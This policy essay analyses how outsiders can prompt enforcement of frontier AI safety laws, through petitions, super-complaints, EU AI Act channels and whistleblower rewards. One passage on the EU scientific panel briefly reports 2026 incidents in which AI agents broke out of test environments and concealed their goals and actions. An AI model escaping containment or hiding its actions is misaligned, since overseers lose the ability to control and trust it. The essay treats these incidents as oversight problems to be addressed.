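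Suing a regulator for failing to decide a complaint can speed up the decision. noyb complained about Spotify in January 2019 and later took Sweden's regulator to court for not deciding. In June 2023 the regulator fined Spotify 58 million kronor, about €5 million. The EU has also adopted a regulation that sets deadlines for cross-border cases. From April 2027, investigations should normally take no more than 15 months, or 12 in simple cases, with up to 12 extra months for the most complex.

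### Canada's unused private action

Under Canada's law, any adult resident can ask the environment minister to investigate an offence by submitting a sworn statement that names the suspect and summarises the evidence. The minister must acknowledge the request within 20 days, investigate, report on progress every 90 days, and give reasons if the case is dropped. If the minister takes unreasonably long or responds unreasonably, the applicant can sue the alleged offender for a court order.

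Nobody appears to have brought such a suit since the Act came into force in 2000. This is more likely because of the conditions for suing than because the threat of a suit makes ministers always respond reasonably. The applicant has to prove that the official response was inadequate, that the defendant committed an offence, and that the offence caused significant harm to the environment. Applicants get no damages if they win and may have to pay the defendant's costs if they lose.

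The harm requirement would not work in a frontier AI law. Safety frameworks exist to prevent disasters, so a suit that has to wait for serious harm comes too late. A developer that released a model without a promised test could not be sued if the model happened to cause no damage.

### What makes an answer more than a form letter

If a law requires the attorney general only to reply to petitions, petitioners will get form letters. Suppose a watchdog complains that a developer promised to test every model for the ability to copy itself to other computers, then released one without publishing a result. The attorney general's office could write back that it had reviewed the matter carefully and would take no action. That reply would meet a 90-day deadline without explaining the decision.

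A useful reply would address the specific promise. The office might say that it reads the framework as requiring a test but not publication, and that it has seen records showing the test took place. Or it might accept that the developer skipped the test but explain that the model was too weak for that to matter. The watchdog could dispute either reply, and other developers would learn how the office reads such promises. The Environmental Protection Agency's denials are often this specific. It rejected a 2009 petition about rubber in tyres partly because the industry standard the petitioner wanted it to impose did not exist.

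The stated reasons must also be the ones the official acted on. In May 2026, CREW argued in another election case that commissioners had explained themselves too late, because their colleagues did not have the explanation when they voted to close the file. Similarly, if an attorney general's lawyers write an explanation only after a petitioner sues, it may defend the decision well without being the reason for it.

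When an office refuses a petition, lack of resources is the hardest reason to deal with. It is often true, and an office that could never give it would have to investigate every petition. But if citing it is enough to end the matter, it will appear in every refusal letter, as the election cases suggest. A frontier AI law could require the office to first address whether the documents in the petition show a violation. If the office can't tell without an investigation and lacks the resources for one, it should have to say that it has reached no view, so that the developer can't present the refusal as a finding that it complied.

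Courts should review some of the attorney general's reasons more closely than others. Judges are good at deciding what a framework requires, so they should give little deference to the attorney general's reading of it. They should mostly defer on whether a case deserves two lawyers for a year, intervening only if the explanation is plainly false or ignores the main allegation. The Court of Justice struck roughly this balance.

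### Reasons without a duty to sue

None of this requires the attorney general to sue anyone. If a court finds the reasons inadequate, it sends the petition back, and the office can refuse again for a better reason. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court let voters challenge the FEC's refusal even though it accepted that the FEC might reach the same result a second time.

That makes the remedy weak against a determined official. The Environmental Protection Agency has refused and later granted only one section 21 petition, which asked for tests on 54 chemicals in North Carolina. It reversed its decision after the 2020 election and cites the new administration's priorities as a reason. Reconsideration works best when the official made a mistake or has since left office.

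A duty to sue would be worse, though. Because a judge can't supervise how hard a lawyer tries, an attorney general who sued only because a judge ordered it could argue the case weakly and lose, setting a bad precedent. The election statute avoids this problem by letting the complainant, who wants to win, bring the case instead.

Making officials give reasons is still useful if it settles what the law means. OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about when a safeguard was compulsory. If the attorney general had been required to state which reading was right, and a court could have corrected the answer, the dispute could have ended without anyone suing OpenAI. But OpenAI would have had a large stake in a case between two other parties. The NRA's long attempt to undo a ruling made in its absence is a good reason to notify the developer of the petition and let it join any court case from the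 start. SCHUFA, by contrast, took part in the case about its records.

### Who sets the priorities

Opponents argue that petitions let outsiders decide how an enforcer spends its time. An office with a dozen lawyers on technology cases might plan to examine how developers secure their models against theft, but have to spend that time answering petitions about missing headings. Discussing the Giffords case, the Institute for Free Speech, which opposes most regulation of campaign spending, argues that groups use the law against their political enemies. Critics of AI companies could do the same.

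Outsiders work mainly from published documents, so an office that handled their petitions in the order they arrived would neglect hidden failures. A single petition can also become expensive. In the fluoride case, the government has defended its refusal through two trials and an appeal.

The workload from frontier AI petitions would probably be manageable. The Environmental Protection Agency has received a little over two section 21 petitions a year, for an industry with thousands of products. If California's attorney general received 20 a year and spent 80 hours on each reply, the replies would take 1,600 hours, or most of one lawyer's year. Court challenges would add to that. Requiring a sworn statement of evidence, as Canada does, would discourage the weakest petitions, and the office could answer several petitions about the same release together.

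Frontier AI laws need a rule for people who file many petitions. Austria's data protection regulator refused to handle a complaint from a man who had sent it 77 complaints in about 20 months. In January 2025 the Court of Justice held that the number alone did not justify the refusal and that the regulator had to show an abusive intention. Frontier AI laws should use the same test, because one competent watchdog might file most of the good petitions. Companies can misuse petitions too. Five of the 41 section 21 petitions came in 2025 from businesses or their allies seeking changes to chemical rules, and the petitioners withdrew all five. Inside EPA's *EPA Closes Out Last Pending TSCA Section 21 Petition Seeking Rule Changes* (2025) reports that trade groups gave no explanation.

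The Toxic Substances Control Act has a good answer to the objection about priorities, though it seldom comes up. Even after a petitioner proves a risk, the judge may let the agency postpone action until a date the judge sets, if the agency is already dealing with greater risks and lacks the resources for this one. An attorney general could use a similar rule to put a theft investigation ahead of a complaint about missing ratings, but would have to persuade a judge that the office really had to choose between them.

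There is also a case for letting outsiders influence enforcement priorities. *Private Enforcement in Administrative Courts* (Sant'Ambrogio 2018) examined more than 80 systems in which federal agencies decide cases themselves and found that agencies rarely enforce alone. Private parties can often file complaints, trigger investigations or demand hearings. Sant'Ambrogio argues that these rights make it harder for an industry or a hostile administration to disable a law by neglecting it. Petitions about a frontier developer would help prevent such neglect mainly by creating a record. An attorney general who refused six well-supported petitions about the same company would have to explain those refusals at the next election.

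### Answering without exposing an investigation

A duty to give reasons could expose a secret investigation, and refusing to answer only when there is one would give it away too.

One solution is for the office to send the petitioner, by the deadline, either a decision with reasons or a neutral notice that the petition remains open. The notice would be the same whether or not the office was investigating, so the developer would learn little from it. As in the draft permission clause, the office would tell a judge in private why the petition was still open, and the judge would check that somebody was working on the case or that there was another good reason to wait. The judge could renew the notice, perhaps every six months, up to a fixed limit. Canada's 90-day reports would reveal too much, because they must describe what the minister has done and plans to do.

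A frontier AI law should require the attorney general's office to tell the judge about every decision it has made on the petition, even if the petitioner and the developer cannot see it yet. The FEC's confidentiality rules kept its votes from the public while its cases were open, and in the Giffords case the court apparently ruled without knowing about the votes.

Once the investigation ends, the office can publish its reasons, leaving out trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. If the office sues, its complaint will be a sufficient response to the petition. Secrecy is often unnecessary; Bonta, for example, announced his investigation of OpenAI.

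## Complaints from designated bodies and expert panels

If anyone may file a petition, the attorney general has to answer competitors and repeat complainants as well as serious watchdogs. A legislature can avoid this by deciding who is entitled to an answer. Britain gives that right to approved consumer groups, and the European Union gives a weaker version to a panel of scientists. Neither system lets the complainant take the company to court. The British system relies mostly on publicity, because an official who must explain a refusal in public will be embarrassed to give a bad reason.

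### British super-complaints

A super-complaint is a complaint about a general problem. Only designated bodies may file one, and the regulator must answer it by a deadline. The *Enterprise Act 2002* (2002) created the procedure, and according to its official notes, the aim is to encourage consumer groups to complain on behalf of consumers collectively. One customer rarely loses enough to justify investigating a whole market, but a group can gather evidence from thousands of customers.

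A group first needs a minister to designate it. According to *Super-complaints guidance for bodies seeking designation as super-complainants*, the minister may do so only if the group appears to represent consumers and meets published criteria. Parliament can annul the designation. When Consumer Scotland, a public body, applied in 2025, the government asked the public for comments. Its evidence included two years of annual reports, offered to show that it acts "independently, impartially and with complete integrity", according to Business Companion's *Consultation on Consumer Scotland's super-complaint application* (2025).

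The complaint must identify a feature of a British market that significantly harms consumers or appears to. *What are super-complaints?* (2015) explains that this feature can be the market's structure or a single seller's conduct. The group should supply documented facts and a reasoned case for further investigation, but it needn't prove that any company broke the law, so a watchdog with no access to a company's records can meet the standard.

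The Competition and Markets Authority, or another regulator responsible for the industry, then has 90 days to publish a response. Section 11 of the Act, *Super-complaints to OFT* (2007), requires the response to state whether the regulator will act, what it will do and why. (The Competition and Markets Authority replaced the OFT, or Office of Fair Trading, in 2014.) The regulator can open an enforcement case, study the market, refer the problem to another body, recommend a change in the law or do nothing.

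Designated groups have used the power sparingly. They sent the competition regulators roughly 15 super-complaints in the Act's first two decades.

One of the most successful complaints came from Citizens Advice, a network of advice charities, in September 2005. It concerned payment protection insurance, which was meant to cover a borrower's repayments after illness or job loss, although many buyers could never have made a valid claim. The OFT responded in three months, then studied the market and in 2007 referred it to the Competition Commission, which could impose remedies. The Commission's main remedy was to ban lenders from selling the insurance at the same time as the loan. The ban took effect in 2012, six and a half years after the complaint, after Barclays had challenged an earlier version.

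The Campaign for Real Ale, a beer drinkers' group, had less success with its July 2009 super-complaint about contracts that oblige pub tenants to buy their beer from the company that owns the pub. The OFT replied that October that it saw no competition problem causing significant harm to consumers, who could choose among many pubs. After the group went to a tribunal, the OFT agreed to look again, but a year later it reached the same conclusion. Parliament passed a law in 2015 to protect tenants of the largest pub companies, but tenants and members of Parliament had campaigned for it for years, so the super-complaint deserves at most a little of the credit. Because the OFT based its refusal on the lack of significant harm to drinkers, the campaigners could see that they needed either better evidence of such harm or a law about tenants.

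For frontier AI, the 90-day answer would be more useful than a slow inquiry afterwards. If a designated watchdog had asked California's attorney general in February 2026 whether OpenAI was interpreting its own framework correctly, the public would have had a reasoned answer by mid-May, the same month OpenAI published its next framework.

### Complaints about online safety

Britain has since extended the idea to its Online Safety Act, which regulates social media, search engines and similar services. The *Online Safety Super-Complaints (Eligibility and Procedural Matters) Regulations 2025* (2025) came into force on 31 December 2025. Ofcom, the communications regulator, issued its guidance on 10 February 2026 (Ofcom, *Statement and Guidance*, 2025). The scheme is therefore too new to have much of a record.

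Here Ofcom decides whether an organisation qualifies when it complains, without a minister designating it first. In Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 15th July 2025* (2025), a record of that day's proceedings, a minister sets out the four criteria. The organisation must represent users or the public, be reliably independent of the companies Ofcom regulates, contribute to public debate as an expert, and be likely to follow Ofcom's guidance. It can count as independent even if platforms fund it and have representatives in its governance. The government hopes the criteria will keep out vexatious complaints without excluding too many useful ones.

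It originally planned to admit only "experienced" organisations, with a record of good research or of working with others. After a consultation, it opened the scheme to newer experts too, as Parallel Parliament's *Monday 9th June 2025* (2025) records. A frontier AI law should do the same, because most of the groups that know how to read a safety framework are only a few years old, and the frameworks themselves are not much older.

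Ofcom has 30 days to decide whether an organisation is eligible, or 15 if the organisation has qualified before, and the regulations restrict Ofcom's ability to pause the deadline. They also limit how often an organisation can complain within six months, though it may ask Ofcom to consider a new complaint in place of an earlier one. This treats frequent complainants less harshly than refusing to hear from them would.

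A super-complaint under the Online Safety Act may rest on a "material risk" of significant harm, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications released final guidance on super-complaints under Online Safety Act*. That would suit frontier AI far better than Canada's environmental law, which requires the harm to have already happened. But Ofcom can accept a complaint about a single company only if it considers the matter particularly important or the complaint concerns effects on a very large number of people. This restriction would suit frontier AI badly, because each developer writes its own framework, so nearly every complaint about a breach will concern a single company.

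### Ordinary complaints under the EU AI Act

Articles 53 to 55 are the part of the EU's AI Act closest to SB 53. They cover general-purpose models and require providers of the most advanced ones to evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces these articles.

Article 85 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85 Right to Lodge a Complaint with a Market Surveillance Authority*, lets any person or organisation complain about a breach to a market surveillance authority, the kind of regulator that checks products on sale. The authority must take the complaint into account and handle it under its own procedures. For some systems, including those that a company builds on its own model, the AI Office is that authority. But complainants may not use the Office's form for breaches of Articles 53 to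 55, according to the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*. A watchdog can therefore use the form to complain about a chatbot, but not about its maker's failure to assess the risks of the underlying model. The Office gives complainants a reference number and tells them if the complaint is outside its remit, but it gives them no date by which to expect a decision.

National regulators get better treatment under amendments adopted in July 2026. If one of them asks the AI Office to act on a system that only the Office may supervise, the Office should announce within four months that it intends to act or explain why not, according to the introductory text published by the Council of the EU (2026). A citizen might get an answer indirectly by persuading a national regulator to make the request. This route also covers only AI systems, not the duties on models.

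Article 89 does allow complaints about those duties, but only from "downstream providers", companies that build their own products on somebody else's model. *Article 89* requires them to set out the facts, the rule concerned and why they think the model's provider broke it. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) adds that complainants must explain why they qualify and cannot remain anonymous. Again, there is no stated deadline for a decision.

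These companies have good technical knowledge but little incentive to use it in a complaint. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* points out that the accused provider can read the file, which the Commission keeps for ten years. A small software company will hesitate to accuse the supplier of its most important component. Companies that compete with the developer, for example by selling a coding tool that also runs on other firms' models, may have the least to lose, so Article 89 discourages them less than it does other customers.

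### Alerts from the scientific panel

The nearest EU equivalent of a super-complaint is the "qualified alert" under Article 90, which only the AI Act's scientific panel can issue. The panel has 60 members, most of them academics, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. It may issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the Act's test for systemic risk, according to Springlex's *Article 90 Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel* (2024). The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to meet that test if training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

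*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the procedure for alerts. Members can start preparing an alert on their own initiative, but a majority of the whole panel, 31 of the 60, must support it. The alert must name a contact at the company and give the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to demand information, evaluate the model or request safety measures, and it closes the alert if it decides against all three. If it first asks the panel for more information, the two weeks begin when it receives the answer. Before acting, the Office must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states.

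Two weeks is much quicker than 90 days, but the implementing regulation doesn't require the Office to give reasons for closing an alert. It does require reasons when the Office turns down the panel's request for a company's documents. The Commission must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, apart from trade secrets and matters touching the EU's strategic interests. Alerts aren't on the publication list, so the public may learn even less than the panel. If the Office can close an alert privately and without explanation, it avoids the embarrassment that makes a super-complaint effective.

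The system also started late. According to *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025), the Commission was counting in July 2025 on alerts to help it watch general-purpose models until it gained full investigative powers in August 2026. But it didn't announce the panel's members until 1 June 2026, so there was nobody to send an alert for ten of the twelve months before those powers began.

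The new panel's first serious business was the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments. It held a special meeting on 9 October, then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed since. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, describes this work and mentions no alert. An alert would probably have added little, because the Office was already using the powers that an alert is supposed to prompt it to use. Alerts matter more when the Office has missed a danger or would prefer not to act on it.

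An alert about a model that escaped during testing might also run into a legal problem. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the Act covers such models.

A separate UN panel of 40 experts has no comparable power over a regulator, but it published its findings. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced an assessment of the Hugging Face attack on 21 September. The panel's immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, but it was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. No official had to reply, but legislators and journalists could read the assessment and ask OpenAI about it.

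### The gap in SB 53

California's law gives outsiders less than any of these. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to review or answer the incident reports it receives from the public. The public can also report only incidents, so people could not use this channel to complain about a missing risk rating.

| Channel | Who may use it | What the official must do |
|---|---|---|
| British super-complaint, Enterprise Act | Designated consumer bodies | Publish a decision with reasons within 90 days |
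| EU complaint, Article 85 | Anyone, but at the AI Office not for breaches of Articles 53 to 55 | Take the complaint into account |
| EU complaint, Article 89 | Companies that build on another company's model | Examine the complaint, with no stated deadline |
| EU alert, Article 90 | A majority of the scientific panel | Act or close the alert within two weeks |
| SB 53 public incident report | Anyone | Nothing, since review is optional |

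### Who chooses the critics

Designation removes most of the motives for abusive complaints. Complainants collect no award or legal fees, and a rival can't complain in its own name. A designated body could offer to drop a complaint in return for a donation, but the regulator could continue the case without it, and the body would risk losing a status that took years to earn. A rival could still pay a designated body to complain on its behalf, and Britain's online safety rules allow designated bodies to take money from regulated companies. This design would therefore also need the funding disclosure in the draft permission clause.

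But the filter would probably save a frontier AI enforcer no more than one lawyer's work. That benefit is small compared with the main drawback of designation, which is that the government chooses its own critics.

The European Commission receives the EU panel's alerts and also has considerable control over the panel. It selects the members and appoints the chair, though the members recommend one. Its staff run the secretariat. It pays members only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so they are not paid for alerts they write on their own initiative. An AI Office determined to avoid trouble would therefore have many quiet ways to discourage the panel. These arrangements do not prove that the panel is timid, and its members include several prominent critics of AI companies. If California's attorney general could designate complainants, one who wanted to protect a local developer could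 choose cautious groups. It would be better for the statute to list the criteria for designation and have someone other than the attorney general apply them.

**Evidence is a harder problem than selection.** A British super-complainant can't demand a company's documents. The EU panel can ask for them, but a third of its members must first authorise the request, and the AI Office must agree that it is necessary and proportionate. Only the member leading the work and two contributors may then read the documents. An alert needs the support of 31 members to pass, so if it depended on those documents, at least 28 of them would have to rely on their colleagues' account. Without such access, the panel must rely largely on what companies choose to disclose. In an open letter described by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, several civil society groups complain that the Act's most demanding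 duties depend on companies' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check them.

The people best able to judge such evidence often have ties to the developers. During their term, panel members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Former employees can serve, and two members, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, used to work at OpenAI. Their experience probably helps more than it hinders, because they know what a laboratory's records should contain. Outside testers also depend on developers, because they need a developer's cooperation to study its unreleased models. An organisation that hopes to be invited back has a reason to accept limits like those OpenAI set for the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

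Designation could solve part of the evidence problem in a law like SB 53. California can't show every petitioner the incident reports and risk summaries it keeps confidential, but it could show them to one or two designated bodies that have a legal duty of confidentiality and take no money from developers. If a report contradicted a developer's published framework, the body could complain to the attorney general, who would have 90 days to publish an answer without the sensitive details. Everyone else would keep the ordinary right to petition, so a group that failed to win designation could still demand a reply. A designated body would still see only what developers had told the state, and would learn that a developer had skipped a test only if someone inside the company reported it.

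## Rewards for insiders who report to the state

An employee who reports that a developer skipped a promised safety test could lose a well-paid job and the trust of colleagues, and SB 53 offers that employee only a ban on retaliation by the employer. Under a whistleblower reward, the state also pays the insider a share of any penalty that results from the report. Unlike a relator, the insider never files a lawsuit, and the state alone decides whether to bring one.

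### How the SEC's programme works

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the country's financial markets, runs the best-known American reward programme. Congress created the programme in 2010, after the financial crisis.

An insider sends the SEC a confidential tip, or an anonymous one through a lawyer. SEC staff investigate if they think the tip is worth pursuing, and the commissioners decide whether to bring a case. If the case produces more than $1 million in sanctions, the agency posts a notice online, and anyone who thinks their information helped has 90 days to claim a reward. Successful claimants share 10 to 30% of what the SEC collects, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

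The information must come from the claimant's own knowledge or analysis, and the claimant must provide it before investigators ask. If a 30% reward would be no more than $5 million, the SEC presumes that the claimant should get the full 30%, unless the claimant took part in the wrongdoing, delayed the report or gave little help. For larger rewards, it weighs how much the information mattered and how much the claimant helped. The SEC pays rewards from a fund that it fills with sanctions paid by violators. The fund held about $319 million at the end of September 2025.

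The table's figures for 2023 to 2025 come from *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (Wang, 2026), and its figures for 2026 come from *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026).

| Fiscal year | Awards | Total | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2023 | 68 | $600 million | $8.8 million |
| 2024 | 47 | $255 million | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | 48 | $60 million | $1.3 million |
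| 2026 | 65 | $158 million | $2.4 million |

Most recipients get far less than the average. Wang calculates that by 10 August 2026, three people had received nearly 90% of that year's money, while 14 had received less than $500,000 each.

Most tips earn no award. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, roughly 12,000 of them from two people. The other 15,000 or so amount to some 300 tips for each award, though the comparison is rough because the awards were for tips from earlier years.

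Claimants can also wait a long time, because the SEC has to investigate, win or settle the case and collect the money before it can pay anyone. In one 2025 decision, it praised a whistleblower for identifying witnesses and documents and saving its staff a lot of time, but paid nothing because it had not yet collected anything from the defendant. Decisions also come in bursts. The SEC denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*, and then made more than half of the year's awards in the last two months.

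Above all, the reward depends on the agency's willingness to bring cases. The SEC (2026) filed 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026, 22% fewer than the year before, according to Law360's *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions*. A claimant can ask a court to review the denial of a reward, but nobody can make the SEC act on a tip. If California copied this programme, the attorney general would keep the sole power to enforce the law. Rewards would help when the attorney general fails to act for lack of information, but not when the attorney general has the information and prefers not to sue.

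### Rewards for reporting unsafe cars

Financial fraud tends to leave large sums for the government to recover, but breaches of safety rules often don't. The closest precedent for frontier AI is therefore the Motor Vehicle Safety Whistleblower Act of 2015. It lets the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of car safety, reward employees and contractors of carmakers, parts suppliers and dealers. The terms are nearly the same as the SEC's, with rewards of 10 to 30% of the money collected in cases with sanctions above $1 million.

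The regulator paid its first reward to Kim Gwang-ho, who had worked as an engineer at Hyundai in South Korea for about 25 years. In 2016 he brought the regulator internal documents about engines that could fail or catch fire. Hyundai fired him. In November 2020 Hyundai and its affiliate Kia agreed to penalties for recalling 1.6 million vehicles too late and giving the regulator inaccurate information. The announced total was $210 million, but only $81 million was cash due at once. The rest was penalties owed only if the companies broke the agreement, and spending on safety improvements. A year later Kim received a little over $24 million, 30% of the cash.

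A frontier AI case could look much like the Hyundai case. Carmakers must tell the regulator promptly when they learn of a safety defect, so a violation depends on what a company's engineers knew and when. Drivers could see engines failing, but only an insider could show what Hyundai had concluded about them. Likewise, the public might see a model misbehave without knowing that the developer had cancelled the test that would have caught the problem.

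But Kim's reward was large because the penalties were large. If the penalties had totaled $1 million, he would have received at most $300,000, five years after he came forward.

The regulator also took nine years to write detailed rules for the programme, although Congress had given it 18 months. It paid Kim before the rules existed, but other engineers had to decide whether to risk their careers without knowing how it would judge their claims. A state law should therefore set the main terms itself.

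### Do rewards bring out more insiders?

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 whistleblowers picked at random from public lists of notable cases. The cases began between 1978 and 2020 and covered 15 industries. Beri and Baker used interviews and news reports to record what had encouraged or deterred each person. At least 87% appeared to have moral reasons for reporting, while money played a part for eight (27%).

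The 27% includes people who expected to gain from their own employer, for example an auditor hoping for a bonus after finding fraud. Only five of the 30 had an outside financial motive, such as a government reward. But just four used a legal process that could have paid them, so the study is weak evidence that rewards don't matter. It also covers only people who reported, which leaves out the employees rewards are meant to persuade, those who kept quiet because the risk was too great.

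Two older studies come closer to measuring the effect of rewards. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC, which did not yet have its reward programme. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where they could often earn a share by filing a qui tam suit, and 14% in other industries. The gap is large, though health care differs from other industries in many ways besides rewards.

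Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, dealt with that problem by comparing regions. A federal appeals court ruling can change how rewarding qui tam suits are, but only in the states the court covers. Where the incentives grew, relators filed more suits, and the Justice Department investigated them for longer and joined a larger share of them. A larger share also ended in settlements. If the extra money had mainly attracted bad claims, the department would likely have joined a smaller share. The settlements are weaker evidence that the claims were sound, since defendants sometimes pay to end weak suits.

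Both studies concern people who could sue on their own if the government declined to. An insider who can only send a tip has less control over whether they get paid, so a reward for tips may have a smaller effect.

British financial regulators reviewed the American programmes in 2014 and advised Parliament against copying them, having found no evidence that rewards produced more or better reports. Dey and colleagues published their study seven years later. Britain's tax authority, which had long made discretionary payments to informants, launched a stronger reward scheme on the American model in late 2025.

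Rewards may also discourage people who would have reported on principle but don't want to look like mercenaries. Beri and Baker cite a review that found conflicting experimental results on this. They still favour rewards, but their data suggest that money is only part of the problem. At least 40% of the whistleblowers they studied had doubted that anyone would act on their report, and at least 43% had feared retaliation. Employees in California also have some reason to doubt that anyone will act, because the attorney general's office won't confirm whether it is investigating.

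### False tips, late tips and bypassed managers

A reward for true reports can also go to people whose false reports succeed. Beri and Baker argue that the number of false tips matters less than how many lead to penalties. If enough false tips led to penalties, a developer would expect to pay a penalty whether or not it followed the law, and would have less reason to follow it. If the enforcer is competent, most false tips take up only the time needed to reject them.

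Handling tips can be a considerable burden, and two people alone sent the SEC 12,000 of them. The SEC can permanently bar anyone who files three or more frivolous claims for rewards, and it barred five people in fiscal 2025. A frontier AI programme limited to current and former employees and contractors of a few companies would be much easier to manage. It would also avoid nuisance settlements, because a tipster has no lawsuit to settle. An employee could still demand money from the developer to keep quiet, but would risk prosecution for extortion.

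Late reports are a more serious problem for frontier AI. Because the reward is a share of the penalty, an employee who sees one violation may gain by waiting for more. Suppose OpenAI had concealed its failure to assign risk tiers in 2026, instead of leaving it visible in public documents. An employee who reported it after the June release would have exposed one violation. An employee who waited until September could have reported three and tripled the reward, but OpenAI would have released two more models without risk tiers in the meantime.

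To discourage insiders from letting violations pile up before reporting them, the SEC cuts rewards for unreasonable delay, as it did eight times in fiscal 2025. Employees who wait also risk losing the reward to a colleague who reports first. A frontier AI law could go further and remove the gain from waiting by letting the first person to report a broken commitment share in the penalties for later breaches of the same commitment.

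Companies complain that rewards tempt employees to bypass managers who might have fixed the problem in a day. SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for safety concerns and to send monthly updates to anyone who raises one. There is little evidence that employees ignore such channels. Half of the people Beri and Baker studied went to someone inside their organisation before going to outsiders. But few of them could expect a reward, so the figure is weak evidence of how they would have behaved if one had been on offer.

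The SEC encourages internal reporting without requiring it. If someone tells the company and then the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats the internal report's date as the date they reported, so they don't lose their place to a colleague who contacts the SEC in the meantime. The SEC may also increase their reward. Under the stricter vehicle-safety law, the regulator may refuse to pay an employee who ignored a properly protected internal channel, unless the employee expected retaliation or thought the company already knew. The SEC's approach would work better for frontier AI. If only five people worked on a test, an anonymous internal complaint about it would barely hide who sent it, so a law that required internal reporting would deter people from coming forward.

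Reward laws often limit payments to auditors and compliance officers because their employers already pay them to report problems. At a frontier developer, though, the safety staff are the people most likely to know that a test never happened, so a rule that treated them as compliance officers would exclude the best witnesses. Excluding only the people responsible for the violation would make more sense.

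### What an insider could earn under SB 53

A 10 to 30% share of the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would be $100,000 to $300,000. But if California also copied the SEC's threshold, which requires sanctions of more than $1 million, an insider who exposed a single violation would get nothing. Two maximum penalties in the same case would meet the threshold and entitle the insider to $200,000 to $600,000.

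Employees of frontier developers have much more than that at stake. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in late 2025 that stock-based pay at OpenAI averaged about $1.5 million per employee. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left the company in 2024, told the *New York Times* that he had risked losing about $1.7 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise it. OpenAI later said it would not take back former employees' shares. The sums may be far higher for the most sought-after employees. Beri and Baker cite Altman's claim that Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though he was complaining about a rival.

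An insider who cared only about money would report if

*q* × *s* × *P* > *r* × *L*

Here *q* is the chance that the report leads the state to collect a penalty, *s* is the insider's share of the penalty *P*, *r* is the chance that the insider loses the job for reporting, and *L* is the resulting loss.

Suppose an insider's report has a one-in-two chance of leading to a $1 million penalty, and the insider's share is 30%. The expected reward is $150,000. Beri and Baker found that whistleblowing hurt the person's career in 43 to 57% of the cases they studied, so suppose the insider also has a one-in-two chance of losing the job. If the loss is one year's stock at OpenAI's average, the expected cost is $750,000, five times the expected reward. The penalty would have to be $5 million for the insider to break even, or $25 million if the report had only a one-in-ten chance of success.

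The sum leaves out salary, legal fees and the remedies an employee might win for retaliation. It also leaves out conscience, which mattered to nearly everyone in the study. A reward doesn't need to make reporting profitable. For someone who already wants to report, $300,000 might cover a lawyer and a year without work. But those expenses start immediately, while the reward might take five years.

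A developer can also outbid the state by offering a departing employee a severance package worth several times the reward in return for silence. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had required employees to give up their right to federal whistleblower rewards. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make disclosures. An AI reward law should void any waiver of the right to a reward.

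A reward law can also fail insiders by defining qualifying penalties too narrowly. California's complaint against OpenAI does not cite SB 53. If a reward law covered only penalties under SB 53, an insider who had supplied the evidence for that complaint would receive nothing. The SEC's programme avoids part of this problem by also paying for certain related cases brought by other authorities. A California law should pay for any successful state case that relies on the insider's information, whichever statute the attorney general uses.

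### Larger and more reliable rewards

The simplest fix is to raise the penalties. Beri and Baker argue that penalties should exceed what a company gains by breaking the law, and that AI insiders may need more than the usual 30% share if penalties stay low. If SB 53's maximum penalty were 1% of annual revenue, it would exceed $5 million for every large developer, since the law defines large developers as those with revenue above $500 million. A 30% share of that maximum would be more than $1.5 million. But companies would fight higher penalties harder, and Beri and Baker warn that very generous rewards might give developers an argument against other rules, such as mandatory audits.

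A legislature that won't raise penalties could set fixed rewards instead. It might offer $2 million for exposing a developer that skipped a test for loss of control, and $20,000 for a minor reporting failure. The insider would know the amount in advance, and it would depend on the danger rather than on how a court counts violations. That would remove most of the incentive to split one omission into twelve violations.

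A fixed reward that exceeds the penalty can make a deliberate violation profitable. With a $1 million penalty and a $2 million reward, a developer and an employee could in theory arrange a violation, collect the reward, pay the penalty and split the remaining $1 million. A large developer is unlikely to admit to breaking a safety law for so little. It is more likely that an employee would neglect a test and then report that it was not done. Refusing to reward anyone responsible for the violation would deal with both abuses, provided investigators can identify those people.

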